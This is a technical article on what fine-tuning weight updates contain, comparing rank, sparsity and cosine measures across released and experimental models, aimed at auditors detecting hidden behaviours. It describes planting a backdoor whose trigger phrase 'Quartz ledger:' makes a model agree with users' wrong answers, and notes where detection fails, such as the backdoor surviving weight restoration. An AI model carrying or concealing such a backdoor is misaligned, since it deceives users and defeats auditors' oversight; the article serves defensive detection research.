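# How much of a fine-tuning update is specific to the trained behaviour, and what that means for detecting hidden behaviours

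## What a fine-tuning update contains and what it takes to detect one part of it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant or a coding tool, and researchers use it to plant odd behaviours in models to find out whether anyone can detect them. This training changes the numbers that make up the model. Some of the change would appear in nearly any fine-tune of the same model, some comes from the subject and format of the examples, some is random, and some produces the behaviour the trainer wanted. An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour has to pick out that last part from the rest, usually without knowing what it looks like.

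In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In one of every eight training examples, a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the model learned to agree with the user's suggestion instead. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until the phrase appears. This kind of planted conditional behaviour is called a backdoor. The phrase is its trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is its payload. Guessing the trigger is hopeless because the model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152, and there are about six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

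### Weights, updates and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers called weights, each of which sets how much one entry of the incoming vector contributes to one entry of the outgoing vector. Even a small model has many weight matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured 168 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights.

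Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step a program compares the model's predictions with the desired text, works out for every weight which direction of change would make that text more probable, and moves the weight slightly that way. Fine-tuning continues the same process on new examples. The model before this further training is the base model, and the fine-tuning update is what remains after subtracting the old weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix:

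ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

Anyone who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can compute ΔW without running either. The base model must be the right one, which is not always easy to ensure. Altaf compared a published fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B with the main published version of its supposed base and found a cosine of 0.00 between the two sets of weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no agreement in direction. The two models did not share a starting point, but the difference between them had roughly the shape of an ordinary fine-tuning update.

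Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description most later work uses of how these parts pass information to each other. For every token, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Each part reads from this sum through some matrices and adds its result back through another.

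*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts the weight matrices into readers, which determine what a layer responds to, and writers, which determine what the layer contributes. This is useful for an auditor because a trigger should appear as a change in the readers and a payload as a change in the writers.

A model's activations are the numbers in its residual stream while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they depend on the text. We can therefore also compare the base model with the fine-tuned model by running both on the same text and subtracting one activation from the other at the same layer and token. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, at each of the first five tokens. Model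 diffing is the general term for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, whether through weights, activations or outputs.

The two main kinds of fine-tuning update are full and low-rank. A full fine-tune may change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. B and A together are called a LoRA adapter, and their narrow dimension is the rank. In GPT-3, a square matrix of side 12,288 has about 151 million entries, whereas B and A at rank 4 have fewer than 100,000 between them. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

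LoRA's saving often comes with little loss in performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning data sets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they produce weight matrices with very different internal structure, so a detector that works on one kind of update may well fail on the other.

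### Breaking an update into directions

"Structure" here refers to the singular value decomposition, a standard tool that rewrites a matrix as a list of simple actions in order of strength (Austin, 2009, *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*). Each action has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. It takes an incoming vector's component along the input direction and produces the output direction multiplied by that component and the singular value.

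An update with two rows, (6, 8) and (4, −3), has no obvious pattern in its entries. But multiplying it by the vector (0.6, 0.8) gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by the perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) gives (0, 5). Both input vectors have length 1, so the update stretches the first tenfold and the second fivefold, and its singular values are 10 and 5. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two vectors, and its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs.

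Petrowitsch and colleagues read the update to a writer matrix this way. The input direction is a pattern of activity inside the layer, the singular value is a gain, and the output direction is what the layer now adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, one hopes to find a large singular value whose output direction pushes the model towards the word "whale".

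Work in this field often summarises an update by its energy and its stable rank. The energy is the sum of the update's squared entries, here 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, 100 + 25. The stable rank is the energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, here 125/100 = 1.25. It would be 2 if both directions were equally strong, and it approaches 1 as the strongest direction's share of the energy grows. A rank-8 LoRA adapter can change a matrix along at most eight directions, while a full fine-tune can change it along all of them.

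There are also two common ways to compare two updates, and they can disagree. Subspace overlap measures how far the strongest directions of the two updates span the same space. The signed cosine treats each update as one long vector and measures how closely the entries agree. Reversing every sign in the example above would give an update with full subspace overlap with the original but a signed cosine of −1, because it acts along the same directions with the opposite effect.

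### Four parts and the runs that separate them

Any update to Khilar's capital-city model would mix four parts. The generic part is shared with fine-tunes of the same base model on unrelated data. The domain part comes from the topic, wording and format of the training examples, which here are short questions about capitals and answers that begin "The answer is". The run-specific part would change if someone repeated the same recipe with another sample of the data or another random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples). The behaviour-specific part is the remaining difference, beyond the variation between runs, that comes from learning to agree with the user after "Quartz ledger:".

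Adaptation to the trigger phrase belongs largely to the domain part of the update. A model trained on many examples containing "Quartz ledger:" will adapt to the phrase even if the answers that follow are honest. A fair comparison therefore needs a model fine-tuned on examples where the same trigger is followed by honest answers.

Nobody can look at a single ΔW and sort its entries into four heaps. Separating the parts takes at least four training runs from the same base model:

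| Training run | Prompts | Answers | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated clean run | Ordinary text on other subjects | Ordinary | Whatever it shares with the planted run is generic |
| Matched control | The capital-city questions, some with the trigger | Always correct | Whatever else it shares with the planted run is the domain part |
| Planted run | The same as the control | Agreement with the user after the trigger | Whatever sets it apart from the control is behaviour-specific, if the gap exceeds the run-specific one |
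| Repeat with a new seed | The same as the planted run | The same as the planted run | Its gap from the planted run is run-specific |

Altaf's experiments come close to this design. Altaf fine-tuned the same base models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, with roughly equal numbers of tokens for each, and repeated each run with a new seed and a new data sample. Altaf also trained one model on preferences, using pairs of answers with the better one marked, and trained a control on the same pairs with the marks swapped in a random half. The control saw the same text but no consistent preference. On new pairs, the model trained on the correct marks favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance.

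The stable ranks of the two updates, as fractions of the largest possible rank, were 0.053 and 0.055. The difference is under 4% of either value but larger than the 0.001 difference between two seeds of the real run, so on this measure learning the preference had a tiny but measurable effect. This result comes from one control run on one model, and half of the pairs in that run were marked correctly, so it is more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating how large such effects usually are.

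The parts are defined only by comparing runs. For any single score, they add up by definition, since the planted run's score equals the clean run's score, plus the difference between the clean run and the control, plus the difference between the control and the planted run. But these differences do not necessarily correspond to separate pieces of the weights that someone could remove. Training is not linear, because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. The triggered examples may therefore change different weights in a model that is also learning to ignore users' suggestions than they would if they were the only examples.

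*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows such interactions in experiments on how training on one task damages performance on another. Freezing the components that both tasks relied on and training only the rest led to better performance on the other task than ordinary full fine-tuning in every combination tested, by 2% to 84%.

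*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration by splitting the effect of LoRA adapters into two pieces. One piece is a constant vector for each matrix, identical for every input to a given fine-tuned model, and the other is whatever varies with the input. The constant piece can differ between fine-tunes, so it is not the generic part of the update. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, the constant piece alone kept 85% of the adapter's improvement, and the varying piece alone kept 61%. These figures sum to more than 100% because each piece can produce much of the same improvement without the other. The energies of the two pieces do sum to 100%, and the constant piece holds 89%, so the varying piece could produce more than half of the improvement with only 11% of the energy.

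### Why size and detectability differ

The size of the behaviour-specific part of an update is a separate question from whether anyone can detect it. Suppose an auditor measures updates with a score, and clean fine-tunes of a base model average 50 with a standard deviation of 2. A suspect model scores 56. If it would have scored 50 without the planted behaviour, the behaviour accounts for 6 of the 56 points, or 11%. But the suspect model's score is also three standard deviations above the clean average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, only about one clean model in 740 would score that high.

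If the clean scores instead have a standard deviation of 12, the planted part is still 6 points and 11% of the total, but it is only half a standard deviation. About three in ten clean models would score at least as high, too many for the score to reveal the planted part. Detection depends on the size of the planted part relative to the spread among clean fine-tunes. A large generic part doesn't prevent detection if it is the same every time, because an auditor can subtract it.

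Khilar's method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the update acts on it, in the hope that the trigger will rank first. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so the scores mostly reflected the base model. Khilar then converted each token's score into the number of standard deviations above its average in clean fine-tunes. A piece of the trigger ranked first after this conversion, whereas the raw scores recovered nothing.

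The calculation depends on the quality of the clean fine-tunes it uses, known as reference fine-tunes. An estimate of spread from five models, the number Khilar used, can easily be off by a third, in which case the three deviations above might be little more than two, or more than four. The significance of a score also depends on how many things are tested. Three deviations is striking for one model on one measure, but among 49,152 tokens about 66 would score that high by chance, again assuming a bell curve. And if the reference fine-tunes come from unrelated data while the suspect was trained on, for example, legal contracts, the extra 6 points may come entirely from the domain part. A matched control would settle that, but making one requires the suspect's training prompts, including the trigger. A researcher who planted the behaviour has those prompts, but an auditor who receives an unknown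 model has to use reference fine-tunes that resemble the suspect more or less well.

### Four questions an auditor can ask

"Detecting a hidden behaviour" can mean at least four things, and a method may succeed at one and fail at another. The most modest is detecting whether anyone tampered with the model at all. Khilar points out that most earlier methods that work from weights alone do only this. They label an adapter as poisoned or clean without identifying anything in it.

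Identifying what was trained in is harder, and the domain part of the update interferes. Minder and colleagues could often recover the subject of a narrow fine-tune from activation differences. They attribute the trace to content shared by all the training samples, and the trace mostly disappeared when they mixed unrelated text into the training data. Such a trace can show that a model was trained on financial advice without showing whether the advice was sound.

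Finding the behaviour's trigger takes another search, in different matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the readers and often found triggers near the top of their ranking, but the trigger ranked just as high in a matched control trained on the same trigger with normal answers. Their method finds what fine-tuning trained the model to read, so an auditor still has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour. Khilar addressed the same difficulty in the training data by adding decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, and counted finding a decoy as a miss.

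Finally, anyone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know which weights cause it. A trigger can show up in weights other than the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

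## Measurements of a single update: size, rank and sparsity

An auditor with a single update can measure its size, how many directions it uses and how many weights it changes. Papers reporting these measurements seem to contradict each other. Some describe fine-tuning as low-rank, meaning that a few directions are enough, and others as nearly full-rank, meaning that the update uses almost every direction the matrix has.

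According to Shuttleworth and colleagues, Aghajanyan and colleagues argued in 2021 that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank", which would explain why training a small number of parameters can reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This motivated Hu and colleagues to propose LoRA. Low-rank updates can work well even though unrestricted training produces updates of higher rank. Biderman and colleagues measured full fine-tunes in 2024 and found, in Altaf's summary, that capturing 90% of an update's energy takes a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that updates from reinforcement learning or preference training in four models had average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

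### Ways of counting directions

The rest of the disagreement comes from different definitions of rank. Nearly every full fine-tuning update has full rank in the strict sense, because hardly any of its singular values are exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures. In the table below, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the singular values of an update, r is the length of the matrix's shorter side, and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is the share of the energy in direction i. The last column applies each measure to a made-up matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

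| Measure | Formula | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 88 |
| Energy rank | Smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 2.0 |

All five results are correct. The matrix has a hundred directions, and one of them holds half the energy. The measures weight the strongest directions differently, so an update can look diffuse or concentrated depending on which measure a paper uses.

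Altaf proposes reporting each measure next to its value for a random matrix of the same shape. For stable rank there is a simple formula. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent random numbers with variance 1, the energy is about mn and the largest singular value is about √m + √n, so the stable rank is close to

mn/(√m + √n)²

For a square matrix, the formula gives a quarter of the side length. Some attention matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B measure 896 by 896, so the result is 224, or 25.0% of the maximum. Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of the model from another, which leaves pure noise, and measured 25.1% to 25.2% for these matrices.

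### Strong directions on top of a long tail

Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia and Python runs from the previous section changed all the attention and MLP weights of two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. A fourth run used the Wikipedia articles with their words in scrambled order, which keeps the vocabulary but leaves little else to learn. The preference runs started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. These are the results for Qwen, averaged over its 168 matrices, with the ranks as percentages of the maximum:

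| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | Energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Python update | 97.5% | 81.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1% | 74.5% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Preference update | 96.6% | 81.0% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
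| Preference update, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Base model's own weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 92.8% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The instruction update has 97% of full rank by the threshold count, which makes it almost indistinguishable from noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction holds seven times as large a share of the energy as the top direction of noise. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the energy. The threshold count also depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. If it includes only directions at least a tenth as strong as the strongest, instead of a hundredth, the same update falls 18% below noise instead of 2%.

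However, being far from noise is not unusual. The base model's own weights are also far from noise, as is the difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints mentioned in the previous section. The stable rank of that difference is 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real instruction-tuning update.

The concentration of an update also doesn't identify what the model learned. On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and Python updates have nearly the same stable rank. On SmolLM2 they differ, at 2.5%, 2.0% and 3.4%, and a second seed moves each value by at most 0.03 percentage points, so the domain does affect stable rank there. But inferring the domain from stable rank requires knowing the rest of the training recipe. The Python runs took fewer training steps than the others because the files are long. When Altaf trained on Python for as many steps as on instructions, the stable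 rank rose from 3.4% to 4.2% on SmolLM2 and from 9.4% to 11.4% on Qwen. The change on Qwen is several times larger than any gap between its three data sets. An auditor who doesn't know how long a model was trained could easily mistake a longer run for different data.

Training on scrambled text produces the most concentrated update on both models, with 21% of the update's energy in a single direction on SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether this is because the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. But the top directions of the instruction and Python updates also push towards frequent words in the later layers, so the concentration remains unexplained. A detector for unusually concentrated updates would flag a model trained on scrambled text.

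The real preference update and its control are nearly equal in size and on every rank measure, including stable rank, but a signed comparison with a second preference run distinguishes them.

### What the singular values leave out

Rank measures use only the singular values, so they ignore the input and output directions, which determine how an update affects the model on a particular text. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. Altaf checked this argument and showed how much ignoring the directions can matter.

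The measurement holds up in Qwen3-0.6B, where the effective rank changes by 0.13%. Altaf then added random noise to the base model, matching the size of the real update in each matrix. The effective rank still changed by only 0.50%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. Altaf also built a fake update with the real update's singular values but random directions. It scores exactly the same as the real update on every measure in the tables above. The model with the fake update solved 5.8% of the problems, while the real post-trained model solves 64.5% in its own chat format. The difference is large, though it comes from one model and one test.

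Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, reached a compatible result. They studied 12 chains of released models, each leading from a base model through one or more stages of post-training. For every stage, the cosine similarity between the singular values of the full weights before and after training was above 0.9999. They then split each update into a part that only strengthens or weakens the base model's existing directions, and a remainder that connects inputs to different outputs or uses directions the base matrix ignored.

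Twenty-five of the stages they tested had improved the average score on five maths benchmarks by at least a point. In 24 of these, removing the first part left the model within 4.3 points of its full score. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.3 points and repeatedly corrected itself in loops, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. So at least for maths, most of the useful change is in how directions connect, which a list of singular values cannot show.

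### The same pattern in released models

Altaf's own runs are small, but thirteen released pairs of models, with up to 8 billion parameters, show the same pattern. Seven pairs are base models with their instruction-tuned versions, three are successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three are code or maths specialists with their base models. Threshold counts range from 91% to 99%, and stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Eight of the pairs are shown here.

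| Update | Size relative to the starting weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, instruction-tuned | 7.6% | 96.4% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 7.8% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.2% | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 8.4% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 2.1% |
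| OLMo 2 1B, instruction stage | 9.8% | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference stage | 0.4% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 0.1% |

Stable rank does not separate the assistants from the specialists here either. The code specialist built on Qwen2.5-0.5B has a more concentrated update than the assistant built on the same model (19.4% against 28.0%), but among the 1.5-billion-parameter models the assistant's update is more concentrated (5.1% against 19.1%). Update size separates the two groups better. The specialists' updates are about as large as the original weights, while the assistants' are between 1% and 13% as large. This is probably because the specialists were trained on far more data.

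### Sparse updates and rounding

The last column of the table counts weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2, half of the weights keep the same stored value. If reinforcement learning changed only a small part of a model, an auditor would have far fewer places to search.

Mukherjee and colleagues found such sparsity across seven training methods, including reinforcement learning and preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates still had almost full rank. This is possible because a matrix can have full rank even if most of its entries are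 zero. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with non-zero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although 99.9% of its entries are zero.

They conjectured that all the learning happens in a small subnetwork. To test this, they repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The new models performed at least as well as the originals, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched the originals to within 0.00001. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this is weak evidence. In Altaf's preference run, the typical change per weight works out to about 0.00007, so most of the trained model's weights would also match the untrained model's at that tolerance.

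The main objection to the subnetwork idea is that rounding can hide small changes to stored weights. Most released models are stored in bfloat16 (bf16), which keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning. One step at that rate usually moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 would need roughly twenty steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

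Their measurements fit this account. At each step about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement learning set-ups, where most changes became zero when the software converted the 32-bit weights to bf16.

These figures are for single updates during training. Small changes can add up over a whole run because the training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared released models before and after training, using a test that accounts for the uneven spacing of bf16 numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which misses some real changes in weights below about 0.002, where the gaps between bf16 numbers are smaller than the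 tolerance. With the new test, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of the weights, but many of its updates no longer look especially sparse.

Raising the learning rate or the numerical precision removes most of the zeros. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which 32-bit precision had the same effect. Altaf ran into the problem by accident, without any reinforcement learning. In a first round of fine-tunes with weights stored in bf16, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, only about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

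Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning in the same format, so rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training text. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged. This explanation is consistent with a role for rounding, because training on text that is already probable under the model produces small changes, which rounding erases.

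Zhu and colleagues think reinforcement learning is also biased in which weights it changes. Their evidence includes five runs from the same base model, on different data, that changed overlapping sets of weights. When they rotated or rearranged the weights of some layers without altering what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. I expect rounding also causes some of this overlap.

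Changes show up more easily in small weights, and all five runs start with the same small weights. Rotating or rearranging a layer changes where those small weights are, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Rounding can also inflate an update's rank, because its errors are scattered like noise and add many weak directions. Altaf simulated these errors and measured what share of each update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The share was more than 90% for most released pairs, but only 13% for the preference stage of OLMo 2 and 3% for its reinforcement learning stage. The high threshold counts of those two updates may therefore come mostly from rounding, as could some of the nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

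### LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes

A rank-8 LoRA adapter has a stable rank of at most 8 whatever it learns, so comparing it with a full random matrix would only reflect that limit. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at how each kind of update changes the full weight matrix. For each fine-tuned matrix, they compared the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values against all the singular vectors of the base matrix. They call one of these ten vectors an intruder dimension if it has a low cosine similarity with every base vector.

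LoRA fine-tunes of LLaMA2-7B contained intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tunes almost never did. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none and resembled a full fine-tune. Intruder dimensions appeared in models trained on code, maths, instructions and text classification, so they reflect the training method more than what the model was trained on.

Intruder dimensions also seem to harm the model more than they help it. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to general language ability. An auditor should therefore not assume that the most conspicuous new direction carries the trained skill.

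Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. A weak new direction blends into the many directions the base matrix already has, but above a critical strength it becomes a singular vector of its own. This critical strength, θ̄, can be calculated from the base matrix's singular values if the new direction is random relative to the old ones. An intruder should then appear once the adapter is multiplied by

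s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value and γ is the fixed scaling factor that LoRA applies to it. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already contain an intruder as trained.

Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of matrices, which is no better than guessing each adapter's median value for all its matrices (83%). The formula is more useful for telling which matrices contain intruders. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranks them correctly about 89% of the time. Intruders usually appear somewhat earlier than predicted, which suggests that trained directions are not quite random relative to the old ones.

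The same calculation explains why full fine-tunes have no intruders. Measured by the participation ratio, the energy of a full fine-tune was spread over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of energy in far fewer directions, but the number of intruders still depends on the base model and the training recipe. With rank-256 adapters, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had an intruder, while none in OLMo-2-7B did. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%.

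## What unrelated fine-tunes of one model have in common

Two fine-tunes of the same model on unrelated data have almost nothing in common when their updates are compared entry by entry. The signed cosines between Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia and Python updates are between 0.003 and 0.006. But the strongest directions of those updates overlap several times more than expected by chance, and Khilar found that two unrelated fine-tunes act most strongly on similar sets of tokens. These findings are compatible because fine-tunes of one model tend to be sensitive to the same inputs but respond to them differently. An auditor can therefore subtract the shared pattern of sensitivity from a score, but subtracting one set of weights from another often makes the results worse.

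### Agreement by direction and by entry

Altaf measured subspace overlap using the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update. The score is 1 if the two subspaces are identical, and 3/16, or 0.19, if they share three directions and the other 13 are perpendicular. The table below also gives the signed cosine and, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of one run's training examples that the other run used too.

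| Pair of updates | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 | Shared examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Python, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Python, short and long run | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.448 | 0.676 | 97% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
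| Instructions and Python | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
| Wikipedia and Python | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| Wikipedia and the same articles scrambled | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |
| Instructions and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

The overlap between runs on unrelated data sets is four to six times the chance level, and on Qwen it is not far below the overlap between two runs on the same kind of data. The cosine separates the two cases much better. On Qwen, the cosine between runs on the same kind of data is at least 13 times that between runs on different data, and on SmolLM2-360M it is about 80 times. The cosines between unrelated runs are tiny, but too far from zero to be accidental. Two random 896 × 896 matrices typically have a cosine of about ±0.001, and averaging over 168 matrices would bring that much closer to zero.

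The scrambled articles give a rough idea of how much of the agreement comes from vocabulary. On Qwen, the cosine between the intact and scrambled runs is 0.068, nearly as high as the 0.080 between two samples of intact articles. Words alone may explain much of the agreement between two Wikipedia runs on this model, although using exactly the same documents in the intact and scrambled runs also favours a higher cosine. On SmolLM2 the corresponding values are 0.100 and 0.329, so most of the agreement there depends on more than the words.

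### When a cosine is a share of the energy

Under some conditions, a cosine shows how much of an update's energy is common to both runs. Suppose two updates are A = G + a and B = G + b, where G is the common part and the remainders a and b are perpendicular to G and to each other. Writing ‖A‖ for the size of A, which is the square root of its energy,

cos(A, B) = ‖G‖² / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

This is the geometric mean of G's share of the energy in A and its share in B. If A and B are equally large, the two shares are equal, and this is simply that share.

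Repeats of one recipe fit these conditions well. Their updates differ in size by only about 1%, and if the runs are independent, G is the average update that the recipe would produce over many repeats. Runs on different data fit less well, because their updates can differ more in size (on Qwen, 6.3 for Python and 10.4 for instructions) and their remainders could oppose each other. If A = G + d and B = G − d, with G and d equally large and perpendicular, the cosine is zero although half of the energy is common. So for unrelated data, a cosine near zero shows that the updates do not agree overall, but it cannot rule out a common part, because opposing remainders can cancel that part's contribution to the cosine.

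With those caveats, the cosines imply roughly the following division of an update's energy:

| Part of the energy | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Common to different data sets | 0.3–0.6% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Common only to repeats on one kind of data | 8–18% | 33–42% |
| Different in every run | 81–92% | 58–67% |

By this measure, the generic part of an update is under 1% of the energy. The run-specific part is the largest on both models, but these figures overstate the effect of the seed because Altaf's repeats also changed the data sample. The two Python runs that share 97% of the shorter run's examples agree far better than the runs with new samples, even though one is more than twice as long. Shared examples may also be why the two instruction runs, with 19% in common, have the highest cosine of the three repeats on Qwen. But the Wikipedia runs agree while sharing only 1% of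 their examples, so shared examples are not necessary for agreement.

In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained 168 rank-16 LoRA adapters for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. They used three seeds for each combination of seven separately trained base models and eight image classification tasks, and trained every adapter on the full training set for its task. Adapters that differed only in seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.424. The average was 0.014 for adapters trained on different tasks from the same base, and about 0.0003 for random adapters of the same size.

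More than half of the energy in these adapters therefore changes with the seed, but their accuracy barely does. For each task, accuracy averaged over the seven base models had a standard deviation of at most 0.11 percentage points across seeds. Most of the energy that changes must be either irrelevant to the task or part of one of many equivalent ways of doing it. Comparing two updates entry by entry can make them look far more different than they are in use.

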